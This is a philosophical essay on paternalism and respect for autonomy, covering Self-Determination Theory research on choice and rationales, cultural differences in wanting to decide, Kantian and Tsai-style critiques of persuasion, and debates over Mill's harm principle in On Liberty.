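Some patients want the doctor to choose for them, rather than offer a shorter list of options. In a 1992 Canadian study by Degner and Sloan, 59% of 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer wanted their doctors to make the treatment decisions. Among 482 members of the public, 64% thought they would want to choose for themselves if they had cancer. Healthy people may overestimate how much they would want to decide once they were ill, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

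People can want the doctor to decide and still want to be heard. Levinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that 52% of 2,765 American adults preferred to leave final decisions to their doctor, while 96% wanted the doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion. At least 48% therefore held both preferences. These people wanted most of what SDT researchers call autonomy support, but not control over the final decision.

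Patients' preferences have also changed over time. In Chewning and colleagues' 2012 review of 115 studies, the proportion of studies in which most patients wanted to share in decisions rose from 50% before 2000 to 71% afterwards. A doctor who relied on the older figures would often misjudge what patients want.

Having to make a painful decision can also make people feel worse. In 2009, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar reported interviews with French and American parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had generally made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had usually made it. The American parents described more guilt and doubt. Hospitals in the two countries differ in many other ways, but in follow-up experiments with imagined cases, people who had to decide also felt worse than people who were told that doctors had decided.

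### Is it paternalism to decide for someone who asks?

Paternalism requires interference without consent. If the smoker says "you choose" and her doctor picks the patch, he has her consent, so he is not being paternalistic even though he decides for her own good. The adviser in premise 3 of the argument for convergence shows respect by leaving the decision with the person, but here that would mean refusing her request. The premise should therefore include letting the adviser decide among the choices he respects.

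With that change, people who find choosing a burden do not seriously threaten the convergence claim, because deciding for them respects their wishes and spares them the burden. Someone who insists on choosing although it will make her miserable is a harder case. The shoppers drawn to the table with 24 jams may have been a mild example. A much more serious one is a father who wants to decide about his baby's life support himself and will feel guilty for years. It would be paternalistic for the doctor to take the decision away to protect him, but it might leave him better off.

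Consent to let someone else decide also has limits. A smoker who asks her doctor to pick a treatment has not asked him to decide whether she should quit. He should choose by her aims, so if she cares most about not gaining weight, he can't ignore that because he considers it vain. Her request may not be genuine if, for instance, he hurried her or made the options sound more confusing than they are.

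The doctor can also be paternalistic by making the patient choose. Suppose he refuses to give a recommendation, although she begs for one, because he believes that patients who decide for themselves do better. He is free to refuse a responsibility he doesn't want. But if he could easily advise her and withholds his view only because he thinks the struggle will be good for her, he is interfering with how she makes decisions, against her will and for her own good. That meets all three conditions for paternalism if we read "interference" broadly.

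### Is autonomy a Western value?

In 1991, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that many Americans think of themselves as independent, defined by their own preferences and abilities, while many people in East Asia think of themselves as interdependent, defined by their relationships with others. If this is right, making their own choices should matter less to people who see themselves as interdependent.

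Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, tested this with American children. Some children chose which word puzzles to solve, some had the experimenter choose for them, and others were told that their mothers had chosen. All groups got matched puzzles, so differences between puzzles could not explain the results. Anglo American children spent the most free time on the puzzles when they had chosen them themselves. According to the figures in Patall and colleagues, Asian American children also spent more time on puzzles they had chosen than on those the experimenter had chosen (d = 1.15), but they spent the most time on puzzles they believed their mothers had chosen (d = 1.06 compared with their own choice). An effect of that size means that about 86 in 100 children in the mother group spent more time than the average child who chose for herself.

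The comparison between mothers' choices and children's own involved only 34 Asian American children, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8. A second study with other children found a similar pattern for choices made by classmates. Bao's partial replication in 2005 suggests that trust mattered. Chinese students were more likely to take up a word puzzle when a mother or teacher had chosen it, but those who were not close to the adult reported more motivation when they had chosen for themselves. These studies all concern children, whose mothers may properly choose for them, so they show little about whether adults want others to decide for them.

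There is some evidence of cultural differences among adults. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies comparing middle-class Indians and North Americans, in which the Indians' choices followed their personal preferences less closely. A doctor who leaves a decision to an Indian patient may therefore learn less about the patient's own preferences, because she may be choosing what suits her family.

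But people outside the West want options too. *Choice deprivation, choice overload, and satisfaction* reports on 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. In most areas of life the researchers asked about, people in most countries had less choice than they wanted. Having too much choice was a common complaint only in the United States. The figures for Russia and India were 6% and 5%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*. Having too little choice was also more closely linked to dissatisfaction than having too much.

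SDT researchers have tested the objection by measuring how willingly people act. In 2003, Chirkov and colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States about practices such as deferring to elders or making decisions alone, and why they followed them. In all four countries, people who followed a practice because they endorsed it tended to have higher wellbeing than those who followed it under pressure, whether the practice was individualist or collectivist. In 2018, Yu and colleagues pooled studies from the United States and East Asia and found that felt autonomy was correlated with higher wellbeing in both, with no clear difference in the strength of the correlation.

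Slemp and colleagues found that autonomy support was linked slightly more strongly to autonomous motivation in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, while relatedness support was linked more strongly to intrinsic motivation in individualist countries. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Westerners needed autonomy and other people needed close relationships. One guess is that each kind of support matters more where it is scarcer.

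Like most of the evidence on wellbeing, these results are correlational. Ryan and colleagues treat an effect as common to different groups if group membership does not substantially change it. This test is reasonable for large differences but can miss smaller ones, especially when results already vary widely between studies within a single country. Country averages also hide differences between people, and a villager in rural China may have little in common with a student in Shanghai.

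### Options and willingness

Both sides can be right because they studied different things. Iyengar and Lepper varied who made the choice, while Chirkov and colleagues measured how willingly people acted. A girl who hears that her mother picked her puzzle has no options and no independence, but she may be entirely willing to do it because she trusts her mother, which would make her autonomous in SDT's sense. So it may be true both that Asian American children care less about choosing for themselves and that acting willingly is good for children everywhere.

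This reply could make the theory impossible to refute, because researchers could say that any child who does well must have been willing. They therefore have to measure willingness separately, as Bao and Lam did in 2008. In three experiments with Chinese fifth-graders, having a choice mattered less to children who were close to the adult choosing for them. In a fourth study, children who did their schoolwork more willingly were more motivated in class, however close they were to the adults. That study was correlational, but it supports separating willingness from choice.

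The reply also weakens the case against paternalism. SDT researchers can claim that autonomy is good for people everywhere because they define it only as acting willingly. Opponents of paternalism usually defend something more demanding, which also includes having real options, knowing about them and being able to refuse. The evidence that these things benefit everyone is much weaker. Patall and colleagues included only studies from the United States and Canada, and the Asian American children did better when they thought their mothers had chosen for them.

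The difference matters in medicine. In a survey of 800 older people in Los Angeles, published by Blackhall and colleagues in 1995, 87% of European Americans but only 47% of Korean Americans believed a patient should be told that she has cancer that has spread. 65% of European Americans and 28% of Korean Americans thought the patient should make decisions about life support.

Suppose a Korean American woman's children ask her oncologist to keep the diagnosis from her and to decide her treatment with them. She trusts her children and takes whatever medicine they bring. She might score high on a questionnaire about felt autonomy, and under the thin notion the oncologist would have little reason to object. An opponent of paternalism would object unless she had agreed to the arrangement. We can't tell from the survey whether she would agree, since nearly half of the Korean Americans thought patients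 should know. Before giving any results, the oncologist could ask her how much she wants to hear and who should make the decisions. If she says her children should decide, he can respect her choice by working with them.

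## Giving reasons as a motivational technique and as a form of respect

Doctors usually explain why they recommend a treatment. SDT researchers call such an explanation a rationale and count it among the supportive behaviours, because people take on a task more readily when they see the point of it. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition think the doctor owes the patient an explanation even if it doesn't motivate her, because she can judge reasons for herself. A good explanation often both motivates the patient and respects her judgment. If it only motivates her, the doctor has been supportive in the psychologists' sense without showing respect, which is a problem for premise 3 of the argument for convergence.

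### What a rationale does in experiments

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, studied how people come to accept dull but important tasks. University students sat at a computer and pressed a key whenever a light appeared. The experimenters varied whether they explained why the task was useful, whether they acknowledged that it might be boring, and whether they used inviting language or words like "should" and "must". In theory, the explanation gives a person a reason that could become her own, the acknowledgement lets her dislike the task without feeling at fault, and the inviting language leaves her feeling that she is doing it by choice.

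Nobody can observe internalization directly, so the experimenters used three signs of it: whether students carried on with the task during a free period, how much choice they said they had felt, and how valuable they said they found the task. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018) report in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* that all three rose with the number of supports a student had received. A minority of the students who received little support also carried on, but their persistence was unrelated to how much they valued the task. They were probably acting out of guilt, so persistence alone is a poor measure of internalization.

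A result about the number of supports does not show how much the explanation adds by itself. In 2008, Jang tested the effect of explanation by telling some students why a statistics lesson mattered and telling others nothing. Engagement declined during the lesson among students who were told nothing, but the explanation largely prevented this decline in the others. A 2013 survey of American high school students by Patall and others was less encouraging. Students whose teachers gave reasons valued their coursework more and felt more autonomous, but only the first difference remained after the researchers allowed for other supportive practices.

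Steingut, Patall and Trimble pooled 23 experiments in 2017. Ryan and colleagues give the results as correlations, which convert to the following standardized differences between people who received a rationale and people who did not:

| Outcome | Effect of a rationale (d) |
|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | 0.41 |
| Value placed on the task | 0.32 |
| Engagement | 0.20 |
| Performance | 0.16 |
| Felt competence | −0.20 |

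About 66 in 100 people who received a rationale felt more autonomous than the average person who did not. But about 58 in 100 people without a rationale felt more competent than the average person with one. Perhaps people worry more about failing when they hear why a task matters. Only a few of the experiments measured competence, so that result is less certain than the others.

Steingut and colleagues found no effect on relatedness, controlled motivation or autonomous motivation. The lack of an effect on autonomous motivation fits poorly with SDT, because internalization should produce it. The explanations increased value and engagement more when the task was uninteresting, and increased engagement more when the person giving them also acknowledged that people might dislike the task.

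Vansteenkiste and colleagues also describe experiments on which reasons work. When pupils were told only that a new exercise class was "important for their future", they felt more guilt and anxiety about not trying but did not come to value the class. Children aged 11 and 12 understood a text better when told that the subject mattered for their health than when told that it mattered for their looks. In another experiment, students read about recycling. Those told that it saves money and helps the community were less involved, and performed worse, than those told only that it helps the community. An adviser who wanted the best result would therefore not have mentioned the savings, even though they are a good reason to recycle.

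### Addressing a person who can judge

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant discusses a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. Kant objects that the lender could not possibly agree to being treated this way. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explained in 1986 that the lender cannot agree because a false promise works only if he does not know it is false. A robber's victim knows what is happening but has no say in it. Deceit and coercion both use someone to get a result without letting him decide whether to contribute to it.

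Honest reasons let people decide for themselves, so some philosophers see giving them as a form of respect as well as an alternative to force. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats giving people reasons to change their minds on moral matters as an essential way of recognizing their rational agency.

Darwall, who objected to the parents in the broccoli example, adds that some reasons depend on who is addressing whom. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on another person's foot. The victim could point out that this hurts, which is a reason for anyone who can stop the pain to do so. Or he could demand that the other person get off, which appeals to his authority over his own foot. The doctor's facts about the smoker's lungs are reasons of the first sort, and would be equally good reasons if she read them in a leaflet. If she replies, "I've understood,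 and I'm going to keep smoking," she is making a claim of the second sort. Her claim gives him a reason to stop pressing her, even if stopping will do her no good. A doctor who gave reasons only to motivate her would take the same reply as a sign that he had not yet found the right approach.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that even an honest appeal to reasons can fall short of respect. He is concerned with beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, while taking pride in having reasoned well. Suppose the smoker insists that the dangers are exaggerated, mainly because the friends she smokes with say so. On Marshall's argument, her doctor has three options. He can recite the evidence and ignore how the belief helps her fit in, which is insensitive. He can tell her that she believes it only to fit in, which is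 uncivil. Or he can appeal to her wish to belong without mentioning it, perhaps by remarking that many groups of friends quit together, which is manipulative.

Marshall is writing about politics, and a belief about cigarettes may matter much less to someone's identity. He also thinks persuasion is often justified. If the person being persuaded gives fully informed, rational consent to it, the disrespect may disappear. If only the good consequences justify it, some disrespect remains, so a person who lied for a good cause may still owe an apology.

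The manipulative option is uncomfortably close to good practice in SDT. Vansteenkiste and colleagues advise teachers to connect their reasons to the learner's goals, values and aspirations. This is considerate if the learner can see what the teacher is doing, but on Marshall's view doing it covertly would be manipulation, even if the teacher used the same words.

### Four tests for a reason

The two ways of thinking about reasons set different standards for the doctor.

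| Test | Reasons as a technique | Reasons as respect |
|---|---|---|
| Must the reason be true? | No, but she has to believe it and see why it matters. | He must believe it, and have taken care to get it right. |
| Must it be his real reason? | No. A reason that matters to her may work better than his own. | He must think it a good reason for her, and not use it to hide another purpose. |
| May she reject it? | She should feel free to, but the technique has failed if she does. | Yes. In a matter that is hers to decide, her answer settles it. |
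| Would he stop if it did not work? | He would try a different reason, or something other than reasons. | He would stop pressing her, but he would not stop being open with her. |

Respect does not strictly require true reasons, because a doctor who passes on a mistaken finding in good faith has not wronged his patient in the way a liar would. He also does not have to share her reasons. He can point out that quitting would make it easier for her to run, even if he has no interest in running himself.

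For the last test, suppose he notices that explaining the purpose of each step makes his patients less confident, as the result on felt competence suggests it might. He should stop if he explains things only to motivate them, but if he owes them the explanation, he should keep giving it and find another way to build their confidence.

A rationale can motivate someone even when giving it fails to respect her. Suppose a doctor asks a smoker to write down every cigarette for a month. He wants the records for a study, and doubts that the diary will help her, since she already knows when she smokes. But he has tried several explanations on earlier patients, and most of them kept writing when he said that the diary would help them understand their habit, so he tells her the same thing. He admits that the diary is tedious, avoids the word "must" and leaves the choice to her. She comes to find the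 diary worthwhile, and keeps it up after the month is over.

This is a complete success by the measures that Deci and colleagues used, because she persists when nobody is checking, feels that she had a choice and values the task. It fails by Kant's standard, because the doctor gave her a reason he didn't believe to hide that he was asking for a favour to his study. She might gladly have done him the favour, but he never gave her the chance to decide about it. He hid only his purpose from her, whereas the doctor who concealed the tablets hid a treatment.

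The honest request might have worked less well. Vansteenkiste and colleagues warn that pupils are unlikely to find a lesson meaningful if the teacher's reason is that someone else requires it, even though that may be the real reason. "I need this for my study" has the same weakness, because it explains why the diary matters to the doctor and not why it should matter to the patient. The doctor could still be honest and look for a way the diary might benefit the patient, but there may not be one.

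The 1994 experiment was similar. The experimenters told students that "doing this activity has been shown to be useful", but wanted them to do it so that they could test the effect of the wording. This is a mild case of the concealment that psychology experiments often require. Still, a rationale can evidently produce internalization, as psychologists measure it, without being the speaker's real reason.

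SDT researchers do care about the adviser's purpose. Vansteenkiste and colleagues observe that teachers often give reasons to get pupils to comply, and can then come across as preaching or pressuring. A teacher who sincerely wants to help will take more care over how and when to explain. This is sensible advice, but it justifies sincerity by its effect on the listener, so, like the practical case for honesty over manipulation, it gives a doctor who can pretend well enough no reason to be sincere.

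### Can honest persuasion be paternalistic?

Honest persuasion is not paternalistic under the definition introduced at the beginning. But Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to recognize or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on something that is hers to deal with.

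Suppose the smoker says she will spend the weekend deciding whether to try the tablets. Her sister, a nurse, doubts the smoker will think of the side effects, and that evening sends her two pages of arguments ending in a recommendation. Everything in them is true, and the smoker can ignore them. But she has not asked for help and has barely started thinking. She could reasonably feel insulted, and she has lost the chance to work the question out for herself.

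The obvious objection is that the sister has not replaced the smoker's judgement with her own, since the smoker can read the two pages and disagree. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that paternalism is wrong because it disregards a person's rational will and substitutes the paternalist's supposedly better judgement. Tsai can reply that judging a finished case is different from building one's own, and that people sometimes care about building their own. This seems right, but it makes the sister's message a much milder intrusion than hiding the cigarettes. Whether the message is paternalistic depends on whether interfering with someone's thinking is enough, which is the same question that came up about shaming.

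*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but explains why differently. On its reading, Tsai thinks such persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life. The reply argues that it is wrong because it is contrary to her will. If the smoker had asked for the two pages, she would still have lost the chance to work everything out for herself, but on the reply's account her sister would have done nothing wrong. If she had instead said, "Please let me think about this on my own," sending them would have been wrong even if it took nothing of value out of her life. The reply is more convincing because it explains why the same two pages can be a kindness to one person and an intrusion on another. It also keeps the complaint about respect separate from any claim about how well her life goes.

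Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she knows or believes. This describes how the sister interferes better than it describes her aim, because she wants the smoker to have better beliefs about the tablets mainly so that the smoker will be healthy.

Advisers can still give their reasons. The smoker asked her doctor for help, so she has agreed to hear his advice on quitting, and if he is unsure whether she wants his opinion on something else, he can ask. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that familiar reasons irritate people and that a good rationale contains something new, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Tsai's argument also supports offering something new, because repeating to a smoker that cigarettes cause cancer implies that she has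 not taken it in. If she has epilepsy and does not know that one of the common tablets for quitting can cause seizures, her doctor can tell her without casting doubt on her judgement, and he should do so even if she has asked for no more advice.

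## Mill's argument that liberty serves wellbeing

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may press advice on an adult who didn't ask for it, as long as the adult makes the decision. Unwanted persuasion therefore troubled him less than it troubles Tsai. Mill also thought that people owe each other help in telling better from worse, and that reading his doctrine as indifference to others was a great misunderstanding. He would prefer an adviser who persuades the smoker to one who leaves her alone.

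Mill argues that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Philosophers call this the liberty principle or the harm principle. It limits both legal penalties and the "moral coercion of public opinion", such as shaming. A friend who thinks the smoker foolish may still tell her so and see less of her, as long as he doesn't do it to punish her. The controlling doctor who warned that a relapse would prove she wasn't serious would fail this test, because he used his disapproval to pressure her.

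Mill makes utility the final test of every ethical question and explicitly gives up any help from "abstract right", though many people would defend such a principle by claiming a right to liberty. He bases utility on the "permanent interests of man as a progressive being", that is, of someone who can learn and improve, so it covers more than pleasant moods. He therefore has to show that liberty makes people's lives go better, and he offers two arguments, one about competence and one about individuality.

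### The competence argument

The fourth chapter of *On Liberty* argues roughly as follows.

1. An adult cares more about his own wellbeing than anyone else does, except perhaps those closest to him.
2. He has far better means of knowing his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. People who overrule him must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which outsiders often misapply even when they are true.

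Conclusion: when others interfere in what concerns only him, they will tend to interfere wrongly.

Mill thinks the strongest argument against public interference is that the majority's view of what is good for other people is as likely to be wrong as right, partly because the majority often considers only its own dislikes. His examples include Puritans who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre, and American states that banned alcohol.

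Mill's argument is stronger against interference by a hostile public than by a doctor who knows his patient and wants her to do well. It is also stronger when the decision depends on knowledge of a person's feelings rather than medical facts. A smoker knows how a cigarette helps her on a night shift, while her doctor knows how it affects her lungs. A decision he forces on her may reflect only what he knows, but if he persuades her instead, she can use both kinds of knowledge. That is a good reason to inform her before anyone decides, but it doesn't show that she will then decide better than he would.

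SDT research provides little evidence about this argument. Researchers have asked whether patients followed a recommendation and how they felt, but hardly ever whether people chose what was best for them. Other research gives some reason to doubt the argument. Many of the employees who had to sign up for a pension themselves never did, and some of them probably meant to. People in the photograph experiment defended a choice they had not made, so people can be wrong even about their own preferences.

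To support his argument, Mill predicted that people of independent character would rebel against coercion and make a show of doing the opposite. Psychologists' experiment on social distancing gives this little support, because people who read the controlling message were no more defiant than people who read nothing.

### The individuality argument

In the third chapter, Mill argues that choosing matters even when someone else would have chosen equally well. A person who lets the world plan his life needs only an "ape-like" ability to imitate. One who plans it himself has to observe, foresee, judge and then stick to his decision. Mill compares these abilities to muscles, which improve only with use. He accepts that others might guide someone down a good path and keep him from harm without his using any of them, but asks what that person would then be worth as a human being. The argument can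 be put like this:

1. People develop judgment, feeling and self-control by making choices, and let them weaken by merely conforming.
2. Having and using these abilities is part of wellbeing, as well as a means to it.

Mill concludes that a good life is worth less to a person if others chose it for him than if he chose it himself.

Mill adds that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He says that a man cannot get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. This point is partly an extension of the competence argument, because it explains why general presumptions fail.

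The conclusion compares a chosen good life with an imposed good life. It doesn't show that a chosen bad life is better than an imposed good one, which depends on the amounts involved. Suppose an adviser considers overruling someone, and the chance that he is right is *q*. She gains *b* if he is right and loses *h* if he is wrong. Either way she loses *v*, the value to her of having chosen for herself. Overruling her makes her better off on average when

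*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *h* > *v*

If the adviser is right half the time, as Mill supposes the public to be, and *b* and *h* are equal, the left side is zero and any positive *v* rules out interference. If he is right nine times in ten, and *b* and *h* are both 10, the left side is 8, so *v* must be at least 8 to rule it out. Mill's competence argument is about *q*, *b* and *h*, and his individuality argument is about *v*.

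SDT research is mainly relevant to *v*. If autonomy support causes a small, lasting improvement in wellbeing, then overruling people probably does them some harm even when the adviser is right. But avoiding a small harm would not justify letting someone make a choice that is likely to kill them. The research also treats autonomy as a cause of wellbeing, while Mill thinks individuality is an ingredient of it, and no survey of mood could confirm that.

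Mill's claim that choosing strengthens judgment, as exercise strengthens muscles, is easier to test. In the experiments that Patall and colleagues pooled, people who had a choice felt more competent but did not clearly learn more. A few minutes with a puzzle is a poor test of how a lifetime of choosing affects judgment. Still, Mill presents the claim as obvious, and these experiments provide little support for it.

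### Where individuality asks for more than felt autonomy

In the third chapter, Mill worries mainly about people who conform without noticing. They ask what someone of their position usually does, and it never occurs to them to want anything else. Mill thinks their capacities have "withered and starved", even though nobody has to pressure them. Many would sincerely agree that they feel "a sense of choice and freedom" in what they do, so they would score as highly autonomous on the usual questionnaires.

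SDT researchers could answer that autonomy, as they define it, includes awareness, which these people lack. Mill does not object to custom as such. He thinks following custom intelligently is better than following it mechanically, so a Korean woman who has considered whether to defer to her elders, and decided that she should, has the individuality he wants. Chirkov and colleagues came closer to measuring this than most researchers, because they asked people why they followed a practice. But someone can endorse a practice without having compared it with another. Mill, following the German philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt, also thinks that people need a "variety of situations" to develop, and a person's own feelings are poor evidence of whether she has had that variety.

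People can also have individuality without feeling very autonomous. An eccentric who lives by her own judgment in a disapproving village might feel guilty and pressured every day. She would score low on the autonomy questionnaires, even though she has the individuality Mill admired.

The contented conformists are a problem for Mill too. If wellbeing is mood and life satisfaction, they may be doing very well. He can call their lives impoverished only by relying on his broader idea of wellbeing, which he admits most people don't share. So he gives those who don't share it another reason to tolerate liberty, which is that others can learn from the new ways of living that original people try out. That may well be true, but it doesn't support the convergence claim, which is about what is good for the person who chooses.

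Maurice Cowling's *Mill and Liberalism*, according to a discussion reproduced on the Victorian Web, accuses Mill of something close to "moral totalitarianism" and of defending only the individuality of superior people. Mill did have a low opinion of the public, which he called "collective mediocrity". But he also says that anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience has a claim to live in his own way, so the charge of elitism fits Mill's tone better than his principle.

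### Do Mill's exceptions follow from utility?

Children are the easiest exception to explain. They know less about their own interests than the adults who look after them, and compulsory schooling, which Mill supported, builds the abilities that make later choices valuable. A sharp line where protection stops is harder to explain. Brink (2007), in *Notes to Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, illustrates the problem with school grades. If protection against one's own mistakes ends at a C, people just above a C get no more of it than people with an A, although they will probably fare much worse. A utilitarian might prefer to give people more liberty as their competence increases. Brink notes that Mill could instead keep the line and offer those just above it more non-coercive help, such as tutoring. Under modern rules, decision-making capacity is usually assessed one decision at a time.

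Mill considers the objection that some adults are no more fit to govern themselves than children. He replies that society had their whole childhood to make them rational, and has itself to blame if it failed. This may show that society has no right to punish them, but who is at fault does not affect whether protection would now make them better off, so a utilitarian needs a different reply to the objection.

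The exception for peoples he called backward is much worse. Mill thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded, because he believed liberty was of no use to people until free discussion could improve them. He had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His reasoning is utilitarian in form, but his beliefs about the people concerned were false, and his own competence argument counts against his conclusion, since adults in India knew their feelings and circumstances far better than officials in London did. *The Arguments of On Liberty* (Turner, 2020) quotes an 1865 letter in which Mill says that one civilised country has "no chance of properly understanding" the internal affairs of another. He had no good reason to expect a foreign ruler to understand an "uncivilised" country any better.

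In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Later versions of the example add that he speaks a foreign language. Mill allows an officer to seize him because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Utility also justifies this well, since holding him back delays him only a moment and may save his life. But Mill's stated reason would justify too much, because smokers don't desire lung cancer either, so he limits it to cases where harm is certain. If the bridge is merely dangerous, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

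Utility doesn't explain that limit so well. On utilitarian grounds, the case for holding the man back should grow steadily with the risk, not disappear as soon as he has some chance of getting across. Mill needs the competence argument to explain the limit, and it works only if other people are bad at judging how much the crossing matters to the man. Mill applies the same limit elsewhere. He accepts warning labels on poisons, because no buyer could wish not to know of the danger. He rejects taxes meant only to make people drink less, although he allows a government that needs revenue to tax alcohol first. He also lists smoking, along with rowing and chess, among the tastes that people may have without blame, although he was writing long before anyone had shown how many smokers it kills.

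The last exception concerns a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thinks the law should refuse to enforce the contract. His first reason is that when someone freely stays in a job or a marriage, that is some evidence that he finds it at least bearable, but a slave cannot leave, so his staying doesn't show that he finds slavery bearable. This is a good utilitarian reason to be more careful about choices that people cannot undo. Mill's second reason is that the man gives up all his future liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. This is a utilitarian reason only if his future choices matter more to his wellbeing than whatever he would get in exchange. A father who sold himself to pay for his child's operation, for example, might be glad of it for the rest of his life.

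Mill describes a court's refusal to enforce the contract as limiting the man's power over his own life, though one could say it is not an exception, because the man remains free to go on serving his master each day if he wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* treats it as a principled exception, since the value of making one's own decisions explains both why people should usually be free and why they may not give up that freedom for good. Mill observes that his reasons apply far more widely but doesn't list the other cases. Those reasons could also justify stopping someone from making a choice that would kill her, because it would end all her future choices.

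### Can utility support an absolute principle?

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and later a judge, attacked Mill on utilitarian grounds in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He argued that compulsion is bad if its aim is bad, if it will not achieve its aim, or if its drawbacks are too great. If none of these is true, he could not see how a utilitarian could object. He also used Mill's own exceptions to argue against him. Mill would let the emperor Akbar coerce Indian princes for their own good, so Stephen asked why an educated Englishman might not coerce an ignorant shopkeeper at home.

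Mill can reply that people who coerce others for their own good usually believe that all of Stephen's conditions are met, and are often wrong. That is a strong reason not to give governments a general power to interfere, but it doesn't answer Stephen about cases where the conditions are met. Mill's explicit arguments are that rulers will abuse the power and that even well-meaning rulers will misjudge what is good for people. The Stanford entry similarly concludes that neither argument is an objection to paternalism that does benefit the person coerced.

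Gerald Dworkin argued in his 1972 article "Paternalism" that Mill's case depends on the premise that compulsion either cannot advance a person's interests or does more harm than good. A utilitarian has to test that premise against evidence, so Dworkin thought it could support a presumption against paternalism but not a complete ban. He also found a different argument in Mill, which values the ability to choose even when the choice is unwise. In Dworkin's view, this argument still allows some paternalism where interference preserves a person's wider freedom, as when people are prevented from selling themselves into slavery. He suggested that rational people would agree in advance to limited interference as a kind of insurance against their own lapses.

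For a long time, most readers thought such objections were fatal. *John Stuart Mill*, an essay on the competing interpretations, describes the traditional picture of Mill as someone who keenly felt the limits of utilitarianism but could not bring himself to abandon it. Later scholars, whom the essay calls revisionists, tried to show that his position is more coherent.

One way to defend Mill is to treat the liberty principle as a rule that utility justifies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought people should follow a rule without recalculating when it usually gives the best results and they cannot reliably identify the exceptions beforehand. This fits his remark that people's errors matter less than "the evil of allowing others to constrain" them, which concerns a general permission to constrain people rather than each case. But Mill also thought people should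 set such rules aside when following them would clearly produce much worse results. A rule justified this way is too weak to support premise 4 of the convergence argument, which requires that the person be better off in every case.

Ten (1980) finds Mill's defence of liberty consistent overall, but only because parts of it are not utilitarian. The text offers good evidence for this, since Mill refuses to weigh a bigot's distress at another person's religion against that person's attachment to it, and compares the bigot to a thief who wants someone else's purse. An ordinary utilitarian would have to count the bigot's distress, even while disapproving of it. If Ten is right, Mill reaches a firm principle by tacitly relying, in part, on the idea of abstract right that he had renounced.

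In *Mill*, Gray stays closer to utility and stresses the interests of a "progressive being", above all autonomy and security. On this reading, firm rules protecting these interests promote happiness better than case-by-case judgments do. Gray later gave up this defence and concluded that Mill's project had failed.

In his Stanford entry, David Brink relies on Mill's view that happiness consists largely in using one's capacities for deliberation. If so, it is very hard to benefit someone by bypassing her judgment, because doing so removes part of the benefit. Rights to basic liberties would then outweigh lesser goods such as comfort, but not automatically goods of the same importance, so the argument is weaker when interference would save someone's life or protect her ability to make decisions. Brink accepts that this individuality argument makes successful paternalism rarer than one might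 think but does not rule it out. That seems to be the most the argument can establish.

### Recent work on competence and individuality

Turner thinks scholars have expected too much of the individuality argument. It supports free discussion and a general presumption against interference, but within a utilitarian theory the value of choosing for oneself, however great, could not justify an absolute ban. On Turner's reading, Mill bases the ban on competence. Mill usually wanted to give each decision to whoever was most competent to make it, and he believed that a rational adult is always the most competent judge of his own good. Turner points to two other strict rules that Mill defends in the same way: towns should run purely local business, and civilised countries should settle their own internal affairs. Turner first defended this view in *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, after rejecting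 four other solutions.

Turner's reading explains why the competence argument appears just where Mill sets out the principle in detail. As Turner recognises, it also makes the principle depend on a claim that is very hard to believe, that people are always, not just usually, the best judges of their own lives. Turner thinks Mill could accept modern findings about poor decisions and drop the absolute ban on paternalism without changing his defence of free discussion and individuality.

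The two arguments may be harder to separate than this suggests. Nys (2006), in *The Tacit Concept of Competence in J. S. Mill's On Liberty*, argues that competence is a precondition for individuality. If so, evidence of incompetence would also affect the individuality argument, at least for people who fall below whatever threshold Mill had in mind. It would matter less for competent people who sometimes choose badly, because they can still exercise their judgment even when they make a mistake.

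Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, objects that Mill never believed what Turner attributes to him. Mill writes at length about fools, people who cannot live within their means and people who cannot resist harmful indulgences, and still forbids others to coerce them. Riley concludes that Mill was not a standard utilitarian, who adds up everyone's happiness and seeks the largest total. Mill distinguished general happiness, which belongs to each person separately, from collective happiness, which is a sum. Riley also counts both the liberty of choosing and the consequences of the choice as parts of the outcome. On his account, the pleasure connected with justice and equal rights is infinitely more valuable than any pleasure that conflicts with it, so no benefit from coercing a competent adult could outweigh her right to choose.

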